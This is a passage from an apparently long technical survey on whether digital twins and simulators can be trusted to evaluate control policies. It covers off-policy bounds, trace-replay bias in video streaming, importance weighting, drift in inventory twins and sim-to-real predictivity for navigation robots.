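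Feedback makes records still harder to interpret. Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins*, describe two systems in which each of two variables influences the other. Records from both show a correlation of 0.5, and an analyst who fitted a line to them would predict that forcing the second variable up by one unit raises the first by 0.5. The actual increase is 0.2 in one system and 0.4 in the other. They also prove that, under certain conditions, two systems can give the same results in every experiment in a finite set and still differ on the question of interest. Analysts therefore need to combine experiments with knowledge of the system's structure.

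### Refuting a twin instead

Data alone cannot show that a twin is correct, so Cornish and colleagues look for wrong predictions. They state hypotheses that must be true of any correct twin and test whether the data contradict them. Each contradiction identifies a situation in which the twin fails, but a twin that passes every test may still be wrong.

The hypotheses build on bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. In the fleet, the old policy braked hard 60% of the time with a mean score of 0.7. Nobody knows how the other 40% of stops would have gone, but each would have scored between 0 and 1. The true mean for hard braking therefore lies between

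$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.42 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.82.$$

These limits hold whatever the drivers knew. They rule out a twin that predicts 0.9, but not one that predicts 0.5 or the faulty one that predicts 0.7. The distance between the limits is the share of cases in which the old policy took a different action, here 0.4. For an action that the old policy never took, the limits are 0 and 1, so the records cannot refute any prediction about it or show that its effects have changed since the engineers built the twin.

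The same reasoning gives limits on the real advantage of a new policy. Suppose it would act differently from the old one in a share $d$ of cases, and the old policy's outcomes in those cases average $m$. In all other cases nothing changes, so

$$-d\,m \;\le\; \Delta_R \;\le\; d\,(1-m).$$

Always braking hard would change 40% of stops, whose outcomes now average 0.5, so its advantage lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval includes zero whatever the share of decisions changed, $d$, and the current mean in those cases, $m$. Without further assumptions, records of the old policy therefore can never show that a new policy is better, but they can show that a simulated gain is too large. If a policy changes 5% of decisions and those cases now average 0.5, it cannot raise the overall mean by more than 0.025. When one decision affects the next, $d$ has to be the share of runs in which the policies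 differ at least once, which for a dispatching rule is nearly all of them.

Long action sequences cause a similar problem for the original bounds. If the old policy matches each of four actions 60% of the time, independently, it matches the whole sequence in only 13% of cases, and the bounds are 0.87 apart. Cornish and colleagues derive bounds for groups of cases defined by what happened during the sequence, and prove that tightening these bounds requires additional assumptions. A treatment sequence that is rare among all patients may be common among those whose blood pressure kept falling, in which case the bounds for that group are much closer together.

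### The test of a physiology simulator

They applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body used in medical education and research. The real data came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at one US hospital between 2001 and 2012. The researchers selected 11,677 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and tracked each one hourly for four hours. Each hour's action combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of drugs that raise blood pressure, giving 25 possible actions.

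The researchers used 5% of the patients to choose the hypotheses and the rest to test them. Each hypothesis concerned one physiological quantity at one hour, after one treatment sequence, in a group of patients defined by sex, age and earlier readings. It set either a lower or an upper limit on the twin's average. This gave 1,442 hypotheses, which the researchers tested against 26,115 simulated patients. They corrected for the number of tests, so that the chance of even one false rejection was at most 5%. They rejected 85 hypotheses:

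| Quantity | Hypotheses tested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in blood | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium in blood | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium in blood | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Calcium in blood | 88 | 5 |
| Glucose in blood | 96 | 5 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in arteries | 70 | 3 |
| Bicarbonate in blood | 90 | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 |

The paper's text lists ten affected quantities, but its tables show only these nine, which account for all 85 rejections. Pulse's chloride levels and skin temperatures were consistently too low, and its sodium and glucose levels were consistently too high. Manski's original bounds led to only 22 rejections among 690 hypotheses. No hypothesis about heart rate or breathing rate was rejected, but this does not show that Pulse simulates them correctly.

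The rejections have less clear implications for comparing treatments. Pulse lets users enter a patient's starting heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, but the other eight quantities in the table start from default values. The test compares average levels, so it cannot distinguish a wrong starting value from a wrong response to treatment. A wrong starting value might affect two simulated treatments about equally and largely cancel in the comparison, whereas a wrong response would not.

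Cornish and colleagues also compared Pulse's average with that of real patients who received the same treatments. They show two groups of patients for bicarbonate, and Pulse was closer to the records in the group where the bounds refuted it than in the group where they did not. For glucose, two pairs of histograms looked almost the same, but the test rejected Pulse in only one.

This can happen because the bounds depend on how often doctors chose the treatment. If they chose it 95% of the time and the outcome averaged 0.7 when they did, the true mean lies between 0.665 and 0.715, so a twin that predicts 0.75 is wrong. If they chose it only 30% of the time, with the same average, the true mean could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.91, so a twin that predicts 0.9 could be right.

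### Replaying a trace that the old policy shaped

Trace-driven simulators avoid modelling the whole system by replaying some of the recorded data, such as past customer demand or network speed, while the new policy runs. This is valid only if the new policy would not have changed the replayed data.

In inventory control, *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) explains that analysts can replay past demand, prices and delivery times if the retailer's orders do not affect them. This assumption is often reasonable. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, checked it with a year-long deployment in which a major retailer randomly chose which of about 20,000 products a new ordering policy would manage. If the policy had no effect on the replayed quantities, they should not differ between the products it managed and the rest.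 Prices and costs showed no clear difference. Demand and delivery times differed slightly but by more than chance would explain, so the assumption was approximately true.

The parts the simulator computed itself were less accurate. Real sales were about 99% of simulated sales, but real order quantities were about 70% of simulated ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the retailer's systems may have altered the policy's orders before they went out, because those systems have limits that the simulator lacks.

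The assumption fails in video streaming. A player downloads a video in short chunks, and an adaptive bitrate algorithm chooses the quality, and therefore the size, of each one. Researchers commonly test new algorithms by replaying the download speeds (throughput) recorded in earlier sessions. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022) point out in *CausalSim* that throughput depends on the chosen bitrate as well as on the network, because a connection takes time to reach full speed.

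As a simplified example, suppose a connection needs 0.3 seconds to start and then carries 5 megabits a second. A 1-megabit chunk takes 0.5 seconds, a throughput of 2 megabits a second. A 4-megabit chunk takes 1.1 seconds, a throughput of 3.6. If the old algorithm chose the small chunk, the trace records a throughput of 2. A simulator that replays this throughput for a new algorithm predicts that the large chunk will take 2 seconds. If the player has 1.5 seconds of video in reserve, the simulator predicts a pause that would not happen. The simulator is therefore biased against algorithms that choose higher quality than the old one.

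Fitting a curve of throughput against bitrate would not fix this. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) notes that hidden network conditions affect both. Algorithms tend to choose high bitrates when the network has been fast, so some of the bitrate's apparent effect on the curve would be due to the network's speed.

### How CausalSim corrects the bias

Alomar and colleagues assume that the algorithm affects the measured throughput but not the underlying conditions, such as the capacity of the slowest link. They also require data from a randomised trial of several algorithms. Because assignment is random, each algorithm ran under the same mix of underlying conditions, so systematic differences in throughput must come from the algorithms' actions.

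In the simplest case, throughput is a factor for the bitrate multiplied by a factor for the network. Suppose one algorithm always chooses the low bitrate and averages 2 megabits a second, while another always chooses the high bitrate and averages 3. The network factors have the same average for both algorithms, so throughput at the high bitrate must be 1.5 times throughput at the low one. A chunk that arrived at 1.6 megabits a second at the low bitrate would have arrived at 2.4 at the high one.

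Real networks need not follow this pattern. With the start-up delay of 0.3 seconds, the larger chunk raises throughput by a factor of 1.8 on a 5 Mbps link, but only by 1.2 on a 1 Mbps link. The general theorem allows a sum of r such products, but it requires at least r measurements per step. If there are A possible actions, it also requires data from at least r × A algorithms that behave differently enough from one another.

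The working version replaces the algebra with three neural networks and gives up the theoretical guarantee. The first estimates the hidden conditions from the bitrate and the throughput. The second predicts from this estimate which algorithm was running. Training pushes the first network towards estimates that make the second one's predictions fail, because in a randomised trial the true conditions contain no information about the algorithm. The third predicts what would happen next under the same conditions if a new algorithm made a different choice.

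The test data covered more than 230,000 sessions with five algorithms on Puffer, a streaming service that researchers use for randomised trials. Users of two of the algorithms had clearly different throughput, although they had been assigned at random. The researchers left out one algorithm at a time, predicted its results from sessions with the other four, and compared the predictions with its actual results. CausalSim's predictions of the share of time that videos spent paused were off by 2% to 28%. A simulator that replayed the traces was off by 49% to 68%, and one that learned from them without the correction was off by 29% to 187%.

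CausalSim ranked two similar algorithms in the wrong order, so its errors could still hide a small advantage. But in a search over more than 150 variants, it predicted that a retuned version of an algorithm called BOLA1 would pause less than a rival called BBA, while the replay simulator predicted that it would pause 34% more. In a later field trial, the retuned BOLA1 paused less than BBA.

The correction does not work when the new policy changes the underlying conditions, as a new routing policy would by sending the video over different links. It also needs a randomised trial, which rules out many factories and hospitals. *Veritas* (2022) instead infers the hidden bandwidth from ordinary traces. Alomar and colleagues note that this method needs no randomised trial but assumes that the relationship between bandwidth and throughput is already known.

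### Reweighting the old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of a new policy from records of an old one, and its basic form needs no simulator. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, describes the standard approach, importance weighting. Runs that the new policy would produce more often than the old one get more weight. If run $i$ had return $R_i$, the estimate is

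$$\hat J_R(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The formula contains only the two policies' action probabilities. The real system responds to each action the same way under both policies, so its response cancels from the ratio and nobody has to model it.

Suppose an old policy sends jobs at random to machine 1 with probability 0.8 and to machine 2 with probability 0.2, and the jobs score 0.5 and 0.7 on average. A new policy would reverse the probabilities. Jobs on machine 1 then get a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, and jobs on machine 2 a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The estimate for the new policy is

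$$0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.2 \times 4 \times 0.7 = 0.66,$$

compared with 0.54 for the old one. This gain of 0.12 would be sound evidence about the real system, provided that two assumptions hold. There must be no unmeasured confounding, since the estimate would be wrong if the old dispatcher had saved easy jobs for machine 2. The policies must also overlap, which means that the old policy has some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Where it has none, as *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) states, no number of recorded runs can reveal the reward that the new policy would collect. First-in-first-out never runs a late arrival first, so this method cannot evaluate earliest-due-date from its records.

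Overlap can also be too weak to be useful. In the example, the average squared weight is 3.25, so 1,000 recorded decisions provide roughly as much information as 300 from the new policy. The weights multiply over a run, so the average squared weight for ten such decisions in a row is $3.25^{10}$, or about 131,000. A million recorded runs would then provide about as much information as eight from the new policy.

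If the new policy always takes one particular action in each situation, every run in which the old policy departed from it gets a weight of zero. The number of runs that remain depends on how often the two agree:

| Chance that the old policy matches each decision | Usable runs per million after 10 decisions | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 904,000 | 605,000 | 366,000 |
| 90% | 349,000 | 5,150 | 27 |
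| 50% | 977 | none | none |

Researchers call this the curse of horizon. One version of the method weights each reward only by the decisions that came before it, but *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that its error can still double with every added step. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that this version does not always reduce the variance over a finite number of steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) replaces the product with the ratio between how often the two policies visit each state. This removes the exponential growth, but analysts have to estimate the ratio, which the paper describes as very difficult from old records alone. Capping large weights also reduces the variance but introduces bias.

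Analysts can check for weak overlap before they trust an estimate. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) first checks whether clinicians ever discharged a patient in each state where a proposed strategy would do so. One such patient per state is enough to pass, so the paper also calculates the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision. Analysts can also choose the policy on one part of the records and evaluate it on another. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) treats using the same records for both as a case of the optimizer's curse.

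### Combining records with a simulator

A doubly robust estimator starts with a model's prediction, which can come from a simulator, and corrects it using weighted records. Suppose the simulator predicts 0.9 for an action that really averages 0.7, and the old policy took that action at random 10% of the time. The error in those records averages −0.2, and each record gets a weight of 10. The correction is $0.1 \times 10 \times (-0.2) = -0.2$, so the estimate falls to 0.7. If the old policy never took the action, the estimate stays at 0.9. If it took the action rarely, the estimate is right on average but very noisy. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) shows that the estimate's variance grows in inverse proportion to the action's probability.

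The most direct remedy is to make the old policy occasionally deviate at random. This creates overlap where the team needs it, and the randomization rules out confounding. In the example of the three lots, the plant could occasionally start lot B first and then return to first-in-first-out. The simulator without masks predicts that this would save 3 hours, but the real plant would lose 5, so even one such trial would raise doubts about that simulator. Only one decision differs from the old policy, so the weight contains a single ratio instead of a long product. However, these trials test only one departure at a time, from situations that the old policy already reaches.

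## Does a digital twin that is continually updated stay valid?

Records from a real system describe it only as it was when they were collected. Machines wear out, product mixes change and customers' habits shift, so a simulator that passed its tests in April can be wrong by autumn. A change in the real system after calibration is called drift, and engineers update digital twins to keep up with it.

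Hua, Lazarova-Molnar and Francis (2022), in *Validation of Digital Twins*, contrast a twin with a one-time simulation study, which uses historical data and fixed parameters. A twin receives sensor data as the plant operates, and its parameters can change. They warn that a validation applies to only one moment, and that the plant may have changed again by the time the twin's advice arrives. They therefore want validation to continue for as long as the twin is in use.

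A digital twin can be updated in two ways. State estimation sets the twin to the plant's present condition, such as which lots are waiting and which machines are down. Recalibration adjusts parameters such as repair times. Neither adds a missing mechanism, and recalibration can hide the omission by distorting the parameters, as in the earlier queue example.

### Checking a factory's twin while the factory runs

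Long averages are slow to reveal a change. If a machine becomes 20% slower and the monitor averages the last 30 days, the average has risen by less than 1% after the first day. Lugaresi, Gangemi and colleagues (2022), in *Online Validation of Simulation-Based Digital Twins Exploiting Time Series Analysis*, compare sequences of single events instead, such as the times between successive parts leaving a station. Their method, dynamic time warping, matches each value in the real sequence to one or more values in the simulated one, keeps the order, and finds the matching with the smallest total difference $d$. They first divide all values by the largest one. The validity index is then

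$$\Theta = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(l_1, l_2)},$$

where $l_1$ and $l_2$ are the lengths of the sequences. If four real gaps last 5 minutes each and four simulated ones last 4, each pair differs by 0.2 after the division, so $d$ is 0.8 and the index is 0.8. The user decides how high the index must be.

This works with little data, but it needs event-level records and a sensible threshold. It can also miss differences in timing. Gaps of 4, 4, 8 and 4 minutes perfectly match gaps of 4, 8, 4 and 4 because the method pairs the long gaps with each other. This matters little for counting parts, but the performance of a policy judged by due dates may depend on when the long gap occurs.

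A twin's forecasts are harder to test because the plant starts from a different state each time, so results from different days do not share one distribution. *Digital Twin Validation with Multi-Epoch, Multi-Variate Output Data* (He, Rhodes-Leader and Song) solves this with percentiles. For each time window, or epoch, the test runs the twin many times from the plant's recorded starting state, using the same control decision as the plant, and finds the real result's percentile among the simulated ones. If the twin is right, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, however much the days differ. A tenth of real results should lie above the twin's 90th percentile, and if a quarter do, its forecasts are probably too low. This part of the test builds on Rhodes-Leader and Nelson's *Tracking and Detecting Systematic Errors in Digital Twins* (2023). If every output passes on its own, a second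 test checks whether the outputs vary together as they do in the twin, for example whether delays at two stations tend to coincide. This second test assumes that the dependence between outputs is the same in every epoch.

He and colleagues tried the method on artificial data with three normally distributed outputs. With 100 epochs, the better of their single-output tests detected a shift in the means of about a quarter of a standard deviation in 89% of trials, but with 20 epochs it did so in only 26%. It mostly missed changes in variance. Even with 100 epochs, it detected a 25% fall 5% of the time and a 25% rise 12% of the time, against a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Such a rise matters for a policy meant to prevent rare long delays, because in a normal distribution it increases the share of results more than two standard deviations above the mean from 2.3% to 3.7%.

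The parts of a large digital twin change at different rates. *Preserving Dependencies in Partitioned Digital Twin Models for Enabling Modular Validation* (Zare and Lazarova-Molnar, 2025) splits the model into sub-models so that engineers can check each on its own schedule. This can locate a fault in one part before the plant's final output changes. But two sub-models can each pass while the whole is wrong, for instance if the second robot on a line has to wait for the first. Zare and Lazarova-Molnar therefore copy the connection point into both sub-models and feed the downstream one artificial arrivals, drawn from a distribution fitted to the flow in the complete model. Drawing from a distribution may lose the order of the gaps between arrivals, such as the run of short gaps when a burst of parts follows a repair. A new dispatching policy upstream would also change the flow, so the engineers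 would have to record it again.

### Classical measures as alarms

Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, turned standard validation measures into alarms for a laboratory crane about a tenth the size of a port crane. After each move, their program compared the measured position, speed and swing of the load with a simulation of the same move. They set each alarm's threshold at the worst value from ten normal moves. To imitate worn bearings, they raised the model's top speed by 2% to 20%, so that the real crane was slower than the model.

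The average relative error in position detected a 2% discrepancy, and the root-mean-square error in speed detected a 5% one. Another measure stayed near or below its alarm level even for large errors, although every measure had responded to a wrong rope length in a purely simulated trial. The two researchers suspect that changing the top speed also changed the path the controller planned, and that each path may need its own threshold. If so, alarms tuned under an old policy may not suit a new one. The alarm levels also rest on only ten normal moves. If nothing changes, the next move has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the highest of ten earlier values, so a crane that makes 100 moves a day would average about nine false alarms a day from each measure.

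Engineers cannot tell from an alarm whether the crane is faulty or the model is out of date, because the same comparison detects both. Mertens and Denil next re-estimated the top speed from the records. The estimates averaged 0.294 metres a second, compared with a measured 0.282, and were closer when the search started from a better guess. Re-estimation works only while the model's equations still hold. If the structure of the system has changed, engineers need a different model, and the paper's method does not cover finding one.

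All these checks use data from normal operation, so they test the twin only on what the deployed policy does.

### What a sold-out store cannot learn

Parikh and colleagues study how much this restriction hurts performance when the system drifts. In their example, a store sells everything it ordered, so the retailer doesn't learn whether it would have sold more with a larger order.

A made-up example helps separate two cases. Suppose a store can order 10 or 20 units a day, and it earns 1 for each unit sold and loses 1 for each one left unsold. Customers want 5 units on low days, 10 on medium days and 20 on high days.

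| | Low, middling and high days | Average sales from an order of 10 | Profit from 10 | Profit from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store A, before | 20%, 60%, 20% | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Store A, after | 20%, 10%, 70% | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Store B, before | 70%, 0%, 30% | 6.5 | 3 | −1 |
| Store B, after | 30%, 0%, 70% | 8.5 | 7 | 11 |

Both stores order 10 and should switch to 20 after the drift. Parikh and colleagues call a drift hidden when the best action becomes one the policy does not take. A hidden drift is visible if data from the deployed policy still determine the new best action, and invisible otherwise. Store A's drift is invisible because the store sells all 10 units on both middling-demand and high-demand days. A digital twin recalibrated daily would reproduce the store's sales perfectly and still recommend the wrong order.

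Store B's drift is visible in its average sales, which rise to 8.5. The retailer can infer from this that 30% of days are low and the rest are high, but only if it knows that the store has no middling days and how much an order of 20 would sell on each kind of day. A simpler recalibration, which updates the forecast for each order size only from sales at that size, would keep predicting a loss of 1 from ordering 20. Recording when the shelf emptied might help store A, since the shelf would probably empty sooner on a high day.

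### Four ways to respond

An operator can choose among four strategies. The first keeps the simulator's original policy and never recalibrates. The second, passive adaptation, recalibrates from on-policy data. The other two, exploration and experiments, try actions that the current policy would not choose. Exploration may try them at any store on any day, with no planned end. An experiment assigns them at random to a sample of stores during a period fixed in advance.

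Parikh and colleagues describe all four approaches using one budget, which is how much profit the operator is willing to lose, as estimated by the current simulator, by departing from the simulator's recommended policy. The budget is zero without recalibration and under passive adaptation, finite for experiments, and unlimited for exploration. The real loss from an experiment can exceed the budget by an amount that grows with the simulator's error on the tested actions. The operator therefore relies on a simulator that may be out of date to judge how much testing they can afford.

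Their theory makes assumptions that favor the simulator. It assumes that stores do not affect each other, and that the way outcomes depend on the store's state, the action and an unrecorded condition, such as the kind of day, never changes. It also assumes that the simulator is exact for the historical period and that only the frequency of the unrecorded conditions drifts. These assumptions rule out structural errors such as a missing mask, so the problems below arise even when the simulator has no such errors.

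If nothing has changed since calibration, no strategy can earn more on average than the simulator's best policy. At the other extreme is a drift that affects only an untried action. In the paper's example, the action in use keeps a constant reward, while the reward of the alternative rises by $D$ in every period in which nobody takes it. The two are equal at time $T_0$. Switching at a later time $s$ would gain $D(s-T_0)$ in each of the remaining $T+1-s$ periods. The product is largest when $s$ is halfway between $T_0$ and the end, so an operator who never switches loses at least

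$$D\left(\frac{T+1-T_0}{2}\right)^2 - \frac{D}{4},$$

where the last term allows for whole periods. With $D = 1$, the loss is about 100 if 20 periods remain after the crossing and about 400 if 40 remain. Recalibrating more often from on-policy data makes no difference in this example, because those data never change.

A further theorem gives conditions under which an experiment beats passive adaptation. It covers one group of similar stores, assumes that the operator knows how each kind of day responds to each order, and replaces random outcomes with their averages. If the drift has ended and the same policy is best under every explanation of the existing data, an experiment only costs money. An experiment can be worthwhile if the operator would otherwise keep a worse policy based on those data, and the gain then grows with the number of stores and the time remaining. It can also be worthwhile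 during a continuing drift if passive adaptation would switch to the better policy much later.

Detecting a hidden change always has a cost. Consider two worlds that differ only in the results of actions the policy never takes. Their records are identical until somebody tries one, so a detector's success rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by no more than the probability of such a trial. If each trial costs at least $p_{\min}$ when nothing has changed, a detector with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and miss rate $\vartheta$ has an expected cost in the unchanged world of at least

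$$p_{\min}(1-\alpha-\vartheta).$$

In store A, one trial order of 20 costs 6 if demand has not changed. A detector that gives false alarms 5% of the time and misses 20% of changes would therefore cost at least 4.5 on average. Noisy sales would require more than one trial order, which would raise the cost.

### The vending-machine study

Parikh and colleagues compared the strategies on a simulated fleet of 999 vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days. Demand at each machine was low, medium or high, and the operator chose among six order sizes. The researchers varied how fast demand shifted, how much of the shift showed up in sales under the old orders, and whether it reached two zones or all nine. They also varied the cost of mistakes. Unsold items stayed saleable for four further days in the low-cost setting, but for one day in the high-cost setting, where they also cost more to store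 and discard.

When mistakes were cheap, nothing improved much on the original policy, with gains of at most about 1% when two zones changed and 4% when all nine did. For expensive mistakes, the next table gives profits relative to never recalibrating. The first two columns are medians over five drift speeds, with the shift in the two main zones absent from the sales data.

| Strategy | Two zones change | All nine change | Nothing changes |
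|---|---|---|---|
| Passive adaptation | +16% | +51% | +1% |
| Exploration, favouring uncertain orders | −5% | +35% | −26% |
| Exploration, by random draws of plausible profits | −42% | +50% | −95% |
| Budgeted experiments | +11% | +72% | −1% |

Experiments did best when the shift was broad and mistakes were expensive. In 16 of the 25 worlds of that kind, the two experimenting strategies earned the most, though by more than two percentage points in only 10. Their advantage over passive adaptation came mostly when the shift happened at an intermediate speed. When the shift was hidden, the main experimenting strategy led by 21 points if half of the shift happened in about 23 days, and by at most 5 if the shift was much faster or slower. Exploration by random draws did best when the shift was slowest. When the shift reversed every 256 days, the experiments' lead fell to 2 points in a fleet of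 27 machines.

Passive adaptation did well without data on the profits from larger orders because its model contained the correct response to each kind of demand. The researchers checked one of the hidden shifts and found that the on-policy data did not determine how common each kind of demand was, yet still implied the right orders. The experiments helped there by allowing an earlier response. The study is therefore less informative than the theorems about invisible drift, the case of store A. It is also mostly a calculation with average outcomes. In randomly sampled fleets of 27 machines, chance alone sometimes moved an earlier version of passive adaptation to better orders, and the experiments' lead shrank to between 1 and 5 points.

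Recalibration sometimes reduced earnings. When demand fell slowly in one zone, a recalibration method that shared data between neighbouring zones also lowered the neighbours' forecasts, though by less. Compared with never recalibrating, this method earned 1 to 3% less, while the same method without data sharing earned 1 to 6% more.

The simulator was useful for deciding whether to test and for estimating what a test would cost. It did not help choose which test to run, since tests picked at random from the same list did about as well when the shift was broad, hidden and expensive.

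### Screening each action in the twin

Some systems also use a twin to check each action before applying it. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a platform for cooling data centres. Engineers first train several policies in the twin. During operation, sensor data update the twin, the stored policies propose actions, and the platform simulates each proposal. It replaces any action that breaks a safety limit with the nearest one that satisfies the limits, then selects the best of the resulting actions. An expert may review the choice before it takes effect. In case studies on a real data centre's cooling system, Zhang and colleagues report energy savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control, with no breach of service commitments.

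The screen simulates a proposed action from the latest measured state, so it can catch a choice that works badly in the twin. A neural network may make such a choice because it rarely encountered the situation in training, or because it was trained before a pump lost capacity, a change the updated twin now includes. The forecast is also short, so errors have less time to build up than in a long training run.

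The screen cannot catch a harmful proposal caused by an error in the twin. If the twin omits masks, the screen would approve starting lot B for the same reason that the policy proposed it. Suppose that of every 100 harmful proposals, 60 arise because the policy is wrong about what the twin predicts and 40 because the twin itself is wrong. A perfect search of the twin's predictions would stop the 60 and pass the 40. Better training makes the screen look even less useful, because it removes proposals that score badly in the twin and leaves those that the twin scores too highly. Choosing the top scorer among several policies adds to the problem, because the highest score is likely to be an overestimate (the optimizer's curse).

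Zhang and colleagues argue that continually updating the twin shrinks its error and so tightens the guarantees on a policy's performance. But their formula uses the largest error over all states and actions, and data on the actions in use may not reduce the error for actions that nobody takes. They also build physical laws into the twin. These laws can make data on tried actions useful for predicting the effects of untried ones, as knowledge of demand did for store B, but only if they describe the part of the plant that the new action affects.

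A screen is more independent of the policy when it uses information that did not shape the policy, such as a separately built model or a direct reading of where the mask is. Experts provide some of this information, but in DCVerse they review the twin's own simulation results, so their review adds independent information only if they know something the twin leaves out.

Operators can also save each forecast the screen produces and compare it with what happens next. If the screen wrongly approved an early start of lot B, a single early start would then reveal the error. The opposite error can last much longer, because if the twin wrongly predicts that a good action will fail, the screen blocks that action every time and operators never see a result that would correct the forecast.

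## Do policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality?

Comparing a twin's forecasts with later events tests it only on the actions the operator took. Researchers can test whether a simulator is useful for comparing policies by running several finished policies in matched simulated and real conditions, then checking whether the differences between policies in simulation agree with those in reality. Predictivity is the degree to which they agree. Most of the evidence comes from robotics, because laboratories can use the same robot, objects and starting positions in simulation and in reality and try many policies, which few factories could do.

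### Three measures of agreement

Let policy $i$ score $S_i$ in simulation and $R_i$ in reality, with averages $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ over $N$ policies. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}.$$

Pearson's correlation equals 1 when the policies' real scores, plotted against their simulated scores, lie on a rising straight line. It is near 0 when the scores have no linear relationship. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so only their order matters.

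Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, object to both. Pearson correlation penalises a simulator that gets the order right along a curve, and it swings with noise when the policies are about equally good. Rank correlation treats swapping two near-equal policies as no better than swapping a good one with a bad one. Their alternative is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, it takes the largest real gap to any policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and then averages these gaps:

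$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\; |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf 1\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

A value of 0 means that the simulator ranks every pair correctly. In an invented case, policies A, B, C and D really succeed in 30%, 45%, 58% and 60% of trials, and four simulators score them as follows:

| Simulator | Simulated success of A, B, C, D (%) | Pearson | Rank | MMRV | Simulated gain of D over A (really 30 points) |
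|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 30, 45, 60, 58 | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.010 | 28 |
| X | 45, 30, 58, 60 | 0.61 | 0.8 | 0.075 | 15 |
| Y | 5, 6, 7, 90 | 0.58 | 1 | 0 | 85 |
| Z | 30, 60, 86, 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 |

W and X have the same rank correlation, although X reverses two policies that are 15 points apart and W reverses two that are 2 points apart. Pearson correlation is lower for Y than for X, although Y ranks every policy correctly. Simulator Z scores perfectly on all three measures but doubles every advantage. A team that needs to know whether a gain justifies switching policies should therefore also compare the simulated and real advantages directly.

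Correlations can also mislead when they pool several tasks. Suppose two policies succeed in 20% and 30% of real trials on a hard task, 50% and 60% on a medium one, and 80% and 90% on an easy one. A simulator that swaps the two scores within every task always ranks the worse policy higher, but the correlation between simulated and real scores over the six points is still 0.92, because the simulated scores are still lower on harder tasks.

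### The robots that slid along walls

The early study *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the results of a 2019 simulated navigation contest would hold on a real robot. The contest was held in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors. The task was to drive to a point given by its distance and direction, and to stop within 20 centimetres of it.

Researchers set up cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room in three layouts, scanned each layout in 3D, and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. They then trained nine policies in other simulated buildings, for 500 million steps each. The policies differed in their visual input (depth, colour images, or depth estimated from colour images) and in the simulator settings used for training. Each policy made 45 journeys in the real room and 45 in the simulated replica, 810 in total. The real journeys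 took 40.5 hours.

With simulator settings close to the contest's, nearly every policy reached almost every goal in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. For a second score, which also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order from reality.

One reason was that Habitat let a simulated robot slide along a wall after hitting it. Policies had learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them, which the real robot could not do because its bump sensors stopped it on contact. The simulation's scoring program also measured each slide as a straight line, so a path could appear to cut through a wall.

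Kadian and colleagues tried 22 simulator settings, combining sliding on or off with eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. They kept the setting with the highest correlation between simulated and real results, which had no sliding and no noise. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for path scores, with 5 pairs still in the wrong order. Real robots do move imprecisely, so the researchers suspect their noise model was wrong.

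They chose this setting using the same nine policies on which they report the improvement, and did not test it on any others. The 0.844 is the best of 22 tries, so it is probably somewhat too high because of mild optimization bias. With only nine policies, its 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 0.4 to 0.97. Luck probably does not explain the whole improvement, though, because the team had found the sliding fault before it began the search. In the published path scores, the correlation is also higher under the new setting whichever policy one leaves out, at 0.83 to 0.91 compared with 0.47 to 0.79 under the old setting.

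Three of the nine policies had trained with sliding on. Under the simulator's old setting, which also had sliding on, their path scores averaged 0.16 higher than in reality, compared with 0.08 higher for the other six. With sliding off, both groups scored about 0.05 lower in the simulator than in reality, so the error barely affected the comparison between them. The three had also trained without movement noise, which may explain part of the difference. One of them scored 0.80 under the old setting, ahead of a policy with the same sensor that had trained without sliding and scored 0.75. In the real room, it scored 0.58 and the other policy scored 0.66.

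### Robot arms from 2024 to 2026

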